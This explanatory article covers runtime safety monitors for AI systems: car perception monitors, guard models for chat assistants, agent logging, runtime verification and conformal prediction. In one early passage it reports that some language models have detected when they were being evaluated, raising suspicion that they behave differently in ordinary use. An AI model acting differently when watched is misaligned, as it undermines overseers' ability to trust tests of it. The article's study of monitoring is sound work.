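# Safety Checks on AI Systems While They Run: Limits of Time, Cost, Access and Checkable Conditions

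## What a runtime check consists of

A runtime check tests an AI system while the system is running and triggers a response when some condition holds. The program or model that runs the test is called a monitor. Safety engineers have long attached monitors to robots and other hazardous machines, under names such as safety kernel, safety bag and emergency layer. Companies that offer chat assistants also use monitors, which they usually call guardrails.

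Learned models need such checks more than ordinary software does, because nobody wrote down the rules they follow. A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images learned to do so from labelled examples, so engineers can't read its code to determine which images it will handle correctly. Testing before release helps up to a point. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a working group of aerospace, railway and car companies, gives the example of a car in a city that has to recognise roughly one obstacle a minute. If the recogniser fails on one obstacle in 1,000, there will be 0.06 failures an hour, or about one in every 17 hours of driving. Because it is so hard to assure learned components at design time, the white paper proposes surrounding them with simple monitors and controllers that catch hazardous behaviour as it occurs.

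The case is similar for language models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on three workshops and 87 papers, points out that tests before release take place in controlled settings and that the same input can produce different outputs. It also notes that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

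A tester can count a system's errors because each test example comes with a recorded correct answer, the ground truth. A monitor in a car has no ground truth, because nobody has labelled the image the camera took a moment ago. If the monitor could find every pedestrian in that image, the car could use it in place of the detector.

### Signal, condition, threshold and response

Two examples recur throughout. In a car, a neural network detects pedestrians in each camera image, and the driving software brakes for them. A monitor runs alongside this detector and scores how much each image differs from the training images. In a chat assistant, a language model answers users' messages. A separate language model, called a guard model, classifies the messages or the answers by computing the probability that a text is harmful.

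The signal is the score or the probability. The condition is what the monitor tests for, such as "this image is unfamiliar" or "this message asks for help with a crime". The threshold is the signal value at which the monitor treats the condition as met, and the response is what happens then. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard form for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Each input x receives a confidence score S(x). The monitor accepts x if S(x) is at least the threshold γ and flags x otherwise.

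The car's check tests for unfamiliar images, but what matters to people on the road is whether the detector has missed somebody. Unfamiliarity and low confidence are stand-in conditions, which engineers can measure and test in place of the error itself. Both match actual errors only loosely. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, stress that some unfamiliar images are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors. Huang and colleagues raise the same problem with uncertainty, since a model can be confident when it is wrong.

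Researchers have paid less attention to the response than to the signal. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors for learned perception end with a flag and leave open what the system should do next. A fallback is the safe behaviour to which a system switches. One well-known design keeps a simpler, slower and more trustworthy controller in reserve. This is hard to do in a camera-guided car, because any controller needs to know where the pedestrians are and only a learned model can provide that information. In practice the fallback is often to hand control to a human driver, which is dangerous when there are only seconds to react, or to brake hard, which is dangerous on a motorway. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, points out that a robot may also do harm by stopping while it is balancing or carrying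 a load. A chat assistant has a safer fallback, because it can decline to answer and the user loses only the answer.

### Before the effect or after it

A blocking check must finish before the output or action takes effect, as when the guard model reads each answer before the user sees it. An after-the-fact check runs afterward. If the guard model reads the day's conversations overnight, for example, the operator can suspend an account or correct a fault, but cannot take back what the assistant wrote.

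The same check can block one effect but come too late to stop another. OpenAI gives an example in the documentation for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building assistants that can use tools such as a search engine or an ordering system. By default, the toolkit starts checking the user's message when the model starts. This shortens the user's wait, but the model may already have run a tool by the time the check flags a problem. A developer can make the check finish before the model starts, which OpenAI recommends when starting the model would cost or risk too much. It recommends running the two in parallel when speed matters more than some wasted work. The toolkit can also wait for a person's approval before sensitive actions, such as cancelling a customer's order.

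In the car, the detector's mistake takes effect gradually, as the car moves towards somebody it has not detected, so no single moment separates the time before the mistake takes effect from the time after. The relevant deadline is the latest moment at which a response can still prevent the harm. Companies use after-the-fact checks on cars to retrain the model, by storing images from the road and labelling them later.

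### What a monitor can read

A monitor's access level is the part of the system that it may read. For language models there are four:

- **Inputs and outputs.** The monitor reads the user's messages and the model's answers as text.
- **Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A run of low probabilities can indicate uncertainty.
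- **Reasoning text.** Many models write out a chain of thought before or between their answers and actions, and a monitor can search it for signs of a mistake or a harmful plan.
- **Activations.** These are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. A small classifier that reads them is a probe.

A company that runs its own model can read all four, while one that rents a model over the internet typically gets the text and perhaps some of the probabilities. Rao and colleagues list the lack of direct visibility into models, including their reasoning, among the gaps that experts reported.

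Car makers have a similar range of options. Ferreira and colleagues sort the monitors that run separately from the detector by what they read: the camera image, the network's internal layers, its output, or another sensor. A separate team can build a monitor that reads only the image without touching the detector. However, such a monitor cannot register that detector's particular weaknesses, and two networks trained on the same images may fail on different ones. A laser scanner provides an independent view of the road, which helps with questions of geometry, such as whether something is at a given spot, but hardly at all with questions of meaning, such as whether it is a person.

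### False alarms and misses

A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful or wrong cases it fails to flag.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Suppose the guard model flags every message whose estimated probability of harm is 0.5 or more, and that this flags 5 per cent of harmless messages and misses 10 per cent of harmful ones. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.8, messages that score from 0.5 up to 0.8 now pass. Some of these are harmless, so the false alarm rate falls, say to 1 per cent, but the rest are harmful, so the miss rate rises, say to 30 per cent. To lower both rates at once, the operator needs a better signal. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless every harmful message scores higher than every harmless one.

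Researchers often summarise a signal's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case receives a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Another common figure is the share of bad cases that a monitor catches when its threshold lets 95 per cent of good cases pass. This convention allows many false alarms when checks are frequent. A car that checks ten images a second would flag 1,800 of 36,000 images in an hour of uneventful driving.

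When harmful messages are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most flags wrong. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the assistant receives a million a day, the guard model with the higher threshold catches 700 of the 1,000 harmful messages. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in fifteen is correct.

What each error costs depends on the system around the monitor. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. They score each situation for safety and, separately, for progress with the task, and add up the scores from that moment to the end of the trip. Then they average over situations:

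- **Safety gain** is the safety total with the monitor minus the total without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the safety total that a perfect detector would reach minus the total with the monitor.
- **Availability cost** is the progress total without the monitor minus the total with it.

Safety gain is the hazard a monitor removes, and residual hazard is what remains. Together they always equal the hazard of the unmonitored detector. A monitor that kept the car parked would remove nearly all of the hazard but make the car useless. Safety gain can also be negative, since a needless emergency stop can cause a crash. The measures account for how serious each error is, because overlooking a pedestrian standing on the pavement often has no consequences. Engineers need labelled data to compute these measures, and the results hold only for the detector and surroundings tested.

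*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) likewise scores a monitor for car perception by its safety gain, on the principle that a monitor should step in only when necessary. Existing monitors also step in when they don't need to. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) pairs a monitor with a method for planning a safe retreat. In its simulations, the monitor sometimes triggered the retreat when the system would have stayed within its safety limits anyway. The method has no way to return to normal operation, so a single false alarm ends the mission.

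### Writing a check down

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that designers specify five things for each condition they monitor. The entries for the car are an example, and their values are invented.

| What to specify | The car's monitor |
|---|---|
| The assumption or constraint | Camera images resemble those on which engineers trained and tested the detector |
| The signal and its update rate | An unfamiliarity score for each image, ten times a second |
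| The threshold or decision rule | Three images in a row with a score that only 1 in 1,000 ordinary images exceeds |
| The response and its deadline | Slow down, and start while the car can still stop short of a pedestrian in its path |
| The responsible authority | The car's controller brakes by itself; the driver confirms the return to normal speed |

To fill in the rows, a designer has to make choices that a phrase such as "monitor for unusual inputs" leaves open. A check that wrongly flags one ordinary image in 1,000 still raises 36 false alarms an hour, and a car that slowed down for each one would annoy people on the road. Waiting for three consecutive flagged images screens out isolated glitches and delays the response by a fifth of a second. It helps less with a low sun or a dirty lens, which spoil many successive images. The last row splits authority between machine and driver because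 people react too slowly to fast physical hazards but are more useful when a situation is ambiguous and there is time to think.

According to the survey, monitors can also fail, through stale data, wrong thresholds, interrupted service or more alerts than anyone can handle, and designers must specify what happens when they do. If a check in OpenAI's Guardrails library for chat assistants cannot run, for instance because the model name is wrong, the library by default treats it as having found nothing and lets the conversation continue. The documentation calls this the fail-safe mode, although safety engineers normally use that term for a system that stops. A stricter setting raises an error instead.

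### Four obstacles

Filling in such a table for a real system raises four difficulties. The check must finish before the deadline. Its overhead, the computation, memory and delay it adds, must be small enough for the system to tolerate. The monitor often has no access to the model's internals. And someone has to state a condition that a machine can test without having the right answer.

The condition is easy to state for simple machines. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can check this by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser senses. The same rule would make a car stop for everything, because the laser does not distinguish a pedestrian from another vehicle. Delseny and colleagues show that a written definition of "pedestrian" helps little. A dictionary defines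 a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" includes them, but the dictionary defines "person" using "human", and each further definition depends on another word that needs defining. Experts on language models report similar trouble. One participant told Rao and colleagues, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

Checking conditions closer to the actual error takes more computation. Huang and colleagues consider the computation needed to score a text for unfamiliarity negligible compared with one run of the model. Checking whether an answer is true, or whether a program does what the user wanted, requires an additional system and substantial overhead. In perception, a check can estimate uncertainty by running several networks on the same image and seeing whether they agree, or by running one network many times with small random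 changes. Five runs take about five times as much computation as one. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the provably accurate methods are infeasible in real time, and that the approximations still either require too much computation or are too unreliable for safety-critical use.

More computation also takes more time, unless the operator pays for additional hardware and runs the work in parallel. In a cascade, a monitor that uses little computation screens everything and passes only doubtful cases to one that uses more. This reduces the average computation per case, but the doubtful cases take the longest to check.

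Restricted access, by contrast, leads to weaker conditions, because a monitor that sees only text cannot test for anything that leaves no trace in the text. Fuller access requires more processing time. Ferreira and colleagues warn that the internal layers of networks that process images can produce more numbers than some real-time systems have time to process. They add that reading several layers at once often works better but takes even longer.

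## What engineers report: interviews and reviews of practice

Engineers who build safety-critical systems meet all four obstacles. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they specify a model's training data and the monitors that check the model while it runs. Eight worked for five companies: a carmaker, a developer of automated driving, a telecommunications company, a manufacturer of industrial cameras and a Swedish firm that optimises neural networks for small connected devices. These eight included developers, a requirements engineer and a manager responsible for functional safety. The other two were academics who had previously worked with machine learning in industry.

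Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The two interviewers independently picked out phrases relevant to the research questions, compared their choices and looked for common themes. Thirteen researchers, three of whom had also been interviewed, then discussed the themes in a workshop. In a second round of coding, the other two authors matched the statements to the themes, so that the interviewers would not simply confirm their first impressions.

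Heyn and colleagues sorted the 77 statements about monitors into 13 themes in five groups: engineers cannot explain the model's decisions, they have no conditions to test, they have no guidelines for choosing data, monitors take up scarce computing resources, and safety standards do not fit. The number 13 is probably an error, because the table of themes marks only 11 as concerning monitors and their later article gives 12. Twelve fits their other totals of 17 themes overall and eight about training data, three of which also concern monitors.

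### Conditions that nobody can state

Five interviewees struggled to define metrics for a monitor to test. One of them, F, a developer and test engineer for automated driving, asked which score would ensure that the system had classified an object correctly. The safety manager said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" A detector usually gives each object it finds a confidence score, so a condition such as "confidence is below 0.6" is easy to write. The manager's difficulty was that nobody knew which errors such a condition would catch.

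Four interviewees could see only what went into the model and what came out. When a vehicle behaves wrongly, F's team cannot tell whether the system misclassified an object, made a bad plan or carried out a good plan badly. Engineers of conventional software can usually trace the cause with a failure model, a description of how a fault in one component spreads through the others until the whole system fails. They also use failure models to decide what to monitor. For example, if they know that a stuck pressure sensor leads to an open valve, they can test whether the sensor's reading has stopped changing. To build a failure model of a neural network, engineers would have to divide it into parts and work out how each can fail, which the four interviewees had no way to do.

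The same vagueness affects the choice of training data. One developer, F, whose team had agreed to collect images "under varying weather conditions", asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Monitoring depends on the answer too, because a monitor can flag unfamiliar weather only if somebody has decided which weather counts as familiar. Engineers also use monitors to collect new images for retraining, but without a measure of variety they do not know which images to keep.

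F described two problems with running a monitor in a car. The car has little spare computing power, so the monitor must use little memory and computation, or perhaps run on a separate device. A monitor that shares a processor with the model can also make the system miss its timing requirements.

A second opinion also lowers the true positive rate, the share of real cases that the system correctly recognises. Suppose a car may change lanes only when its detector finds a free gap and a monitor agrees. If the detector finds 95 of 100 free gaps and the monitor wrongly rejects five of those, the car can use only 90. F accepted that the second opinion was good for safety but said it made the whole system perform worse. This loss of performance is the availability cost that Guerin and colleagues propose to measure.

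### From a supplier's secrecy to a missing condition

Heyn and colleagues think several of these complaints have a common cause. F's team could not see inside its network because the supplier would not disclose the details. From this and other remarks, the researchers infer that suppliers protect their intellectual property, so engineers cannot inspect the model's inner states or work out how it fails. Without that insight, engineers cannot relate the model's confidence to its actual performance. They then learn little from a condition on confidence, and they have nothing else to base a check on.

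The evidence for this chain is thin. It was derived by comparing the words that interviewees used, and the first link is supported by two quoted remarks from F. In one, F says that a neural network is a black box in itself and that nobody can say anything about its inner behaviour. In the other, F blames the supplier. These explanations differ, because if the first is right, F's team would be unable to predict the network's failures even if the supplier handed over the entire network. F is also the source of five of the eight quotations that illustrate the findings on monitors, so one person's situation influences much of the account. The companies' own contact persons also proposed the interview candidates.

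A more basic objection to the second link is that engineers can relate confidence to performance without seeing inside a model, as long as it reports a confidence score and they have labelled images of their own. They can take all the detections with a score near 0.9 and count how many are correct. If 70 per cent are, they know that a score of 0.9 from that supplier's model means about a 70 per cent chance of being correct, and they can set a threshold accordingly. The result holds only for images like the ones they labelled, so they still need to know which roads, weather and lighting to include. For this purpose, the difficulty of defining variety may matter more than the supplier's secrecy, though access to the model's internals could still provide a better signal.

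The interview study recommends that companies avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property, relate confidence to clearly defined measures of performance, and choose training data systematically instead of by habit. It also recommends dividing safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which would allow the monitor to be smaller and faster. If the training data covered night driving well enough for a detector to work reliably in the dark, the monitor would not have to step in at every dark image. However, engineers would then have to set requirements for the training data, which they also told the interviewers they could not do.

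Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, returned to the same interviews and asked whether better planning of a system's architecture could help. They propose that teams describe the data, the model, the operating conditions and the safety measures in separate documents and record how these depend on one another. In their simplest example, a team might require every training image to have at least the brightness needed to identify an object. The monitor can then compute the average brightness of each incoming image and raise an alarm when it falls below the same minimum. The team already stated this condition when it chose its data, and checking it takes little computation and no access to the neural network.

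Brightness is still a stand-in condition, and such a monitor catches only the kinds of trouble the team foresaw when it wrote the data requirement. The architectural framework the authors used had no concern that covered overhead. They suggest that a team that plans its monitors as part of the system from the start should not be surprised by how much computing power the monitors need, but they did not build or test a system this way.

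The later article also reports that six specialists in requirements engineering, all attending one project meeting, rated its conclusions. All six agreed that engineers need methods for identifying conditions for runtime checks and that confidence should have a clear relation to performance. Four agreed that restrictive protection of intellectual property should be avoided, one was neutral and one disagreed. Three agreed with dividing safety requirements between model and monitor, and three were neutral. The sample is tiny, but it supports the claim that conditions are missing more than the claim that secrecy is the reason.

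### Standards without a failure rate for software

Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing learned models. The main standard for carmakers, ISO 26262, covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A principal engineer explained that it gives guidance on how many hardware faults per hour are acceptable, but no failure rates for software. For software, it relies on a prescribed development process.

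The distinction makes sense for conventional software, whose faults are mistakes that careful work can prevent. A neural network is also software, but it will get some share of its inputs wrong however carefully engineers develop it. Engineers could compare a figure such as Delseny and colleagues' estimate of 0.06 failures an hour for an obstacle recogniser with a hardware limit, but they have no equivalent limit for software.

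Companies therefore often base their safety argument on a conventional monitor that contains no learned model. One developer objected that this makes safety depend on the monitor instead of the model, when it should depend on both. Relying on the monitor in this way also makes it harder to build. The safety manager pointed out that a monitor with a safety rating may have to share a computer with a model that has none. Engineers must then prove that a fault in the model cannot disturb the monitor, for example by overwriting its memory or corrupting the messages it receives.

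Dividing the requirements between the model and the monitor, as Heyn and colleagues recommend, would leave the monitor with less to check. But engineers could do this only by assigning the model a stated level of reliability, and the principal engineer complained that ISO 26262 has no such figure for software. New standards may change this. The 2024 article by Heyn and colleagues lists two that were emerging at the time, ISO/IEC 5469 on functional safety and AI systems and ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and AI in road vehicles. The interviewees were talking about the standards their companies already used, so their complaints don't show whether the new ones give engineers a usable failure rate or a condition to monitor.

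People who work with language models have the same complaint about standards. At workshops Rao and colleagues held in 2025, participants said they had no standards against which to monitor a system in use. One wanted a common layer so that the same security monitoring would work across providers. Rao and colleagues also cite a study that found ISO standards and the EU's AI Act define an AI system differently.

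### What reviews of practice add

Ten interviews cannot show how common any of these difficulties is. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) gives a wider but less direct view. It reviews 136 publications on monitoring, of which 100 are academic papers and 36 are grey literature (such as company blogs, tool documentation and papers without peer review). The review leaves out language models. It also excludes papers that present only a new way of detecting unfamiliar or changed data, because they do not explain how the method would fit into a working monitoring process.

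A gradual loss of accuracy comes up as a reason for monitoring about twice as often in the grey literature as in academic papers (28 per cent against 13 per cent), while safety violations come up about twice as often in academic papers (17 per cent against 8 per cent). The difficulty of specifying what a monitor should do, which was prominent in the interviews, appears only in academic papers, at 4 per cent or less.

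Naveed and colleagues counted publications, not engineers, so the low figure does not mean that the difficulty is rare. Companies that sell monitoring tools have little reason to write about it, and researchers often start from a condition they have already chosen. Most publications also name no particular application, since their methods are meant to work anywhere, whereas a condition such as "the gap ahead is free" belongs to a particular machine doing a particular job. One participant in the workshops of Rao and colleagues had met this conflict because every use case computed its metrics differently, which prevented the team from building monitoring into a shared platform.

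The review also describes how engineers monitor a model when they do not have the correct answers. The most common way to monitor performance is to compare the model's predictions with the correct answers and compute the share it got right. This suits a model that predicts house prices, because each sale eventually reveals the price. The check is made after the fact and can show that accuracy has dropped over the past few months. When the correct answers are not available, engineers track the model's confidence, compare its predictions with those of a second model trained for the same task, or train a separate model to predict the first one's errors. They can also compare incoming data with older data, although Naveed and colleagues note that a change in the data does not always affect performance.

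Nearly half of the publications describe monitoring that needs no ground truth, and a smaller group, mostly grey literature, describes monitoring that needs it in some cases. Lack of labels is also a more common motive in the grey literature (8 per cent) than in academic papers (3 per cent). The review suggests that academics often assume labels will be available. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops also lacked reliable reference answers to measure a system against. They asked how to set a baseline and how far performance may depart from it before somebody has to act.

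Some of the participants' organisations have not decided what to do when a monitor raises an alarm. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was when a monitor detected an anomaly, and others asked who had the authority to act on a finding. Ferreira and colleagues found the same gap in research on learned perception.

The workshops drew on many more people than the interviews did: 33 from US federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts, and 157 at a larger event. But Rao and colleagues worked from notes and written contributions, not recordings, and they use "monitoring" for any measurement of a system after release, including user surveys and field studies. This broad definition may explain why workshop participants, unlike the interviewees, seemed less troubled by what to monitor than by how to monitor it when checking whether a system still works as intended. It is easy to name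 accuracy or user satisfaction over a year as something to track, whereas F needed a condition that a computer in a moving car could test.

Participants also worried that they would monitor whatever was easiest to measure. They mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is plentiful instead of where the answer is likely to be. Confidence scores are an obvious temptation because the model produces them with every output.

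### Logging costs and records split between firms

A monitor can only test what is recorded or passed on to it. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, can produce a great deal of material to record. In the opinion article *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a hypothetical bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, fetching credit histories and flagging legal risks. They argue that if the bank logged every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents, storing and processing the logs would become impractically expensive.

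Money would not solve the whole problem, because the records are spread across companies that do not share them. The bank is in much the same position as F's team, except that it may depend on several suppliers rather than one. In the workshops held by Rao and colleagues, some participants said they could not see what outside applications did with their data, and others said they had trouble collecting logs from systems that run on many computers. The law can also prevent sharing, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot pass on without consent.

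Srikumar and Nguyen suggest a shared log format that would record the model an agent called, the tools it used and the data it accessed, with privacy rules built in from the start. Until the industry agrees on a format, they advise companies to monitor agents according to risk, giving less attention to one that summarises meetings than to one that checks loan applications. They say companies now choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets.

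They also recommend keeping fewer logs and point to computer networks, where operators often record only a sample of the traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. Sampling is useful for estimating how often something happens, but it is a poor basis for a blocking check because a sample of one in 1,000 would almost always miss a single harmful payment by an agent. A bank could sample the records of routine steps, but it would have to check every payment.

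Someone must also review the alerts. In network security, analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and miss important ones. At the bank, a reviewer would have to judge whether an agent's decision about a client was defensible or discriminatory, which takes time and knowledge of banking. Only one of the publications that Naveed and colleagues reviewed aimed to protect engineers from too many alerts.

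Some people argue that companies should restrict what agents can do, for instance by confining them to a closed environment, instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted, and that monitoring can catch the rest. This overstates what monitoring can do, because someone has to choose a monitor's condition in advance too. An unforeseen failure triggers an alarm only if it happens to change something the monitor measures. Full logs help here because investigators can search them afterwards for things nobody had thought to test.

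People's accounts are a better guide to which of these overheads they meet than to how large the overheads are. F did not say how much memory a monitor may take up in a car, and Srikumar and Nguyen give no figure for logging. They do give one for output screening at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, where classifiers at first added 23 per cent to the computation. Anthropic later reduced this to about 1 per cent by arranging its checks as a cascade. An engineer who said before that change that the check used too much computation might have said a few months later that it used little.

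## Which conditions can be checked at all: results from theory

The engineers whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed could not say what a monitor should test. But even an exact condition may be impossible to check. A rule such as "never enter the junction on red" applies to a car's whole future, whereas a monitor has only a record of what the car has done so far. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, studies what a program can determine from such a record.

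*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) defines three verdicts for a monitor. The verdict is "violated" if the record so far, followed by any possible endless continuation, would break the rule, and "satisfied" if it would keep the rule under every such continuation. If some continuations would keep the rule and others would break it, the verdict is "not yet known".

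### Red lights and unanswered requests

Computer scientists classify rules by whether a finite record can settle them. A rule is a safety property if every behaviour that breaks it does so by some definite moment, after which no continuation can undo the violation. It is a liveness property if every finite record can be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks introduced the usual definition of a monitorable property, which Bauer and colleagues adopted. Under this definition, a property is monitorable if every finite record has some finite continuation that would lead to a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied". That continuation may not occur, so a monitor may never reach a verdict.

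A monitor for the junction rule might read the colour of the light and the car's position ten times a second. It must also store whether the car was in the junction at the previous reading, because a car that entered on green may finish crossing after the light changes. The verdict is "not yet known" until the car enters on red, and "violated" permanently after that. It can never be "satisfied", because the car may always come to another light. The rule is therefore a safety property. Checking it takes hardly any computation, because the monitor needs only three states (outside, inside and violated) and updates its state with each reading. Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that builds the smallest possible monitor for any rule in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Their monitors also reach each verdict as early as the record allows.

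No monitor can ever give a verdict on the rule "every request is eventually answered". A request that has waited for an hour may still get its answer, so the monitor can never report a violation. Even when every request so far has been answered, a new one may come in and go unanswered, so the monitor can never report that the rule is satisfied either. This rule is a liveness property, but monitors can give verdicts on some liveness properties. For "the first request is eventually answered", the monitor can return "satisfied" when the answer arrives, though it can never return "violated". Rules that no monitor can settle are common. In experiments by Bauer and colleagues, 44 per cent of the formulas considered were not monitorable.

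A time limit solves the problem by turning the rule into a safety property. If the system must answer every request within five seconds, the monitor starts a clock at each request and returns "violated" if five seconds pass without an answer. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, show how to construct monitors for rules with clocks. But someone has to choose the limit, and the new rule is not quite what the operator wanted. A good answer after six seconds violates the rule, and an empty reply after four seconds satisfies it unless the rule also defines what counts as an answer.

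Many rules for AI agents, such as "never delete a file without approval", are also safety properties.

### A condition derived from a proof

A check on the junction rule reports a violation only when the car is already in the junction, so a blocking check needs a condition that gives earlier warning, such as "the car can only just stop before the line". Deriving such a condition requires a mathematical model of how the car moves.

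Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, do this for a neural network that drives a simulated car on a motorway. They explain the method with a simpler car, which must stay at a positive position p and can set its velocity v directly. Its controller chooses a new velocity at least every T seconds. If the controller picks only velocities for which p + Tv > 0, the car will still be at a positive position when the controller next chooses. By induction, the car stays safe forever, however the controller chooses among these velocities.

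A technique called ModelPlex turns such a proof into a formula that a monitor can test each time the controller makes a choice. In the simple example, the formula requires p + Tv > 0 for the new velocity. If the car is at 10 metres and T is half a second, the monitor accepts a velocity of −15 metres per second, because the car would move at most 7.5 metres before the next choice. It rejects −25 metres per second, because the car could move 12.5 metres.

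The network's car follows another car in a single motorway lane. Prebet and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as any car can and the network's car has only its guaranteed minimum braking power. The monitor computes where each car would come to rest. It accepts an action only if the cars would not touch even if the network's car did not react again for T seconds.

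As an invented example, suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and are 5 metres long, and that T is half a second. The network's car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and the car in front at 8. The network's car then needs 90 metres to stop, and the car in front needs 56.25. The distance between their front bumpers must therefore exceed 38.75 metres if the network's car brakes at once. Holding its speed for another half-second raises the minimum to 53.75 metres, and accelerating at 3 metres per second squared for that time raises it to 63.35. At a distance of 60 metres, the monitor would let the network brake or hold its speed but not accelerate.

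This is a more elaborate version of the factory robot's braking-distance rule. The monitor needs only positions, speeds and a few multiplications, without having to work out the best action or read the network's activations.

Prebet and colleagues tested the monitor on a network that had learned to drive in a simulator where other cars rarely braked hard. They then made the car in front brake hard, starting every run from a situation where the network's car could still avoid a crash. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the monitor and in none with it, whether the monitor replaced a rejected action with braking or with the network's highest-rated action that passed the check.

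A second network, trained on more emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 runs even without a monitor. The researchers then searched mathematically for every situation in which it would choose an unsafe action. Simulations started from those situations produced 8,713 crashes when the car in front braked hard. A check on each action protects against such cases even if nobody has found them beforehand.

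The proof applies only while the surroundings behave as the mathematical model requires. One version of the monitor normally also tests this, by checking whether the model could explain each observed change, and intervenes only if the model could. In early experiments, the simulator departed from the model so much, sometimes producing speeds outside the model's limits, that this test would in effect have disabled the monitor in most states. The researchers therefore reduced the test to whether the car could still avoid a crash from the current state, and they adjusted its speed limits. With the reduced test, the monitor works in the simulator, but it no longer detects every departure from the model, and the proof does not cover what happens after one.

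Some of the other mismatches were basic. Prebet and colleagues built the system for a competition whose written specification described "brake" as slowing the car. In the default configuration of the competition's simulator, "brake" instead lowered a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. The researchers had to change the configuration and train a new network before their formula applied. They also found 221 simulated crashes in which the car had braked as the proof required. These crashes disappeared when the simulator computed motion in finer time steps.

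### Estimating a safety margin from images

The simulator gave the monitor the position and speed of each car. A real car has to estimate them, often from camera images, and the estimates can be wrong. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that check conditions on distances and speeds using only images.

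Each condition is expressed as a safety margin. If a robot must stay at least 1 metre from pedestrians and the nearest one is 1.4 metres away, the margin is 0.4 metres. A negative margin means the robot has broken the rule. For "the robot has kept its distance over the last five readings", the margin is the smallest of the five margins. All the conditions concern a limited stretch of the past, so they can be checked without waiting for future behaviour.

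A neural network estimates the margins from the images, and sometimes its estimates are too high. Hoxha and colleagues correct for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs a set of recorded episodes with known margins. In its simplest form, it has these steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.10.
2. In each of n calibration episodes, measure how far the network overestimated the margin, counting an underestimate as zero.
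3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 1,000 episodes and α = 0.10, this is the 901st.
4. While the system runs, subtract that error from every estimate.

With probability at least 1 − α, the corrected estimate does not exceed the true safety margin. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new episode and the calibration episodes could swap places without changing any probabilities. The new episode's error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 901st calibration error is at least 901 in 1,001, or just over 90 per cent.

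The probability averages over the calibration episodes the engineers happened to collect and over the new episode. In the weaker of the guarantee's two versions, it also averages over a random moment within the new episode. In the stronger version, the corrected estimate has to be low enough at every moment of the episode, so the engineers calibrate with the largest error in each episode. Neither version ensures a 90 per cent probability for a particular image, for foggy evenings or for the moments when the robot is in danger.

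The researchers tested their monitors on real traffic recorded by Waymo, a company that operates driverless taxis. One safety-critical condition held at 96 per cent of the moments tested. With the weaker guarantee, one of the monitors certified 85.0 per cent of all moments as safe, and 98.5 per cent of those certificates were correct. But it also certified 31.9 per cent of the moments at which the condition did not hold, a figure that would be called the miss rate for other monitors. It could miss this many violations and still meet its guarantee of 90 per cent because violations made up only 4 per cent of the moments.

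With the stronger guarantee, the same monitor certified no unsafe moments, but it certified only 52.0 per cent of all moments. For a condition that held 62 per cent of the time, it certified 4.3 per cent. A car that slowed down whenever it lacked a certificate would make very little progress.

The number of calibration episodes also limits how small engineers can make α. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 episodes, so guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million would require about a million episodes with known margins. With only that many, the monitor would have to subtract the largest error in the set.

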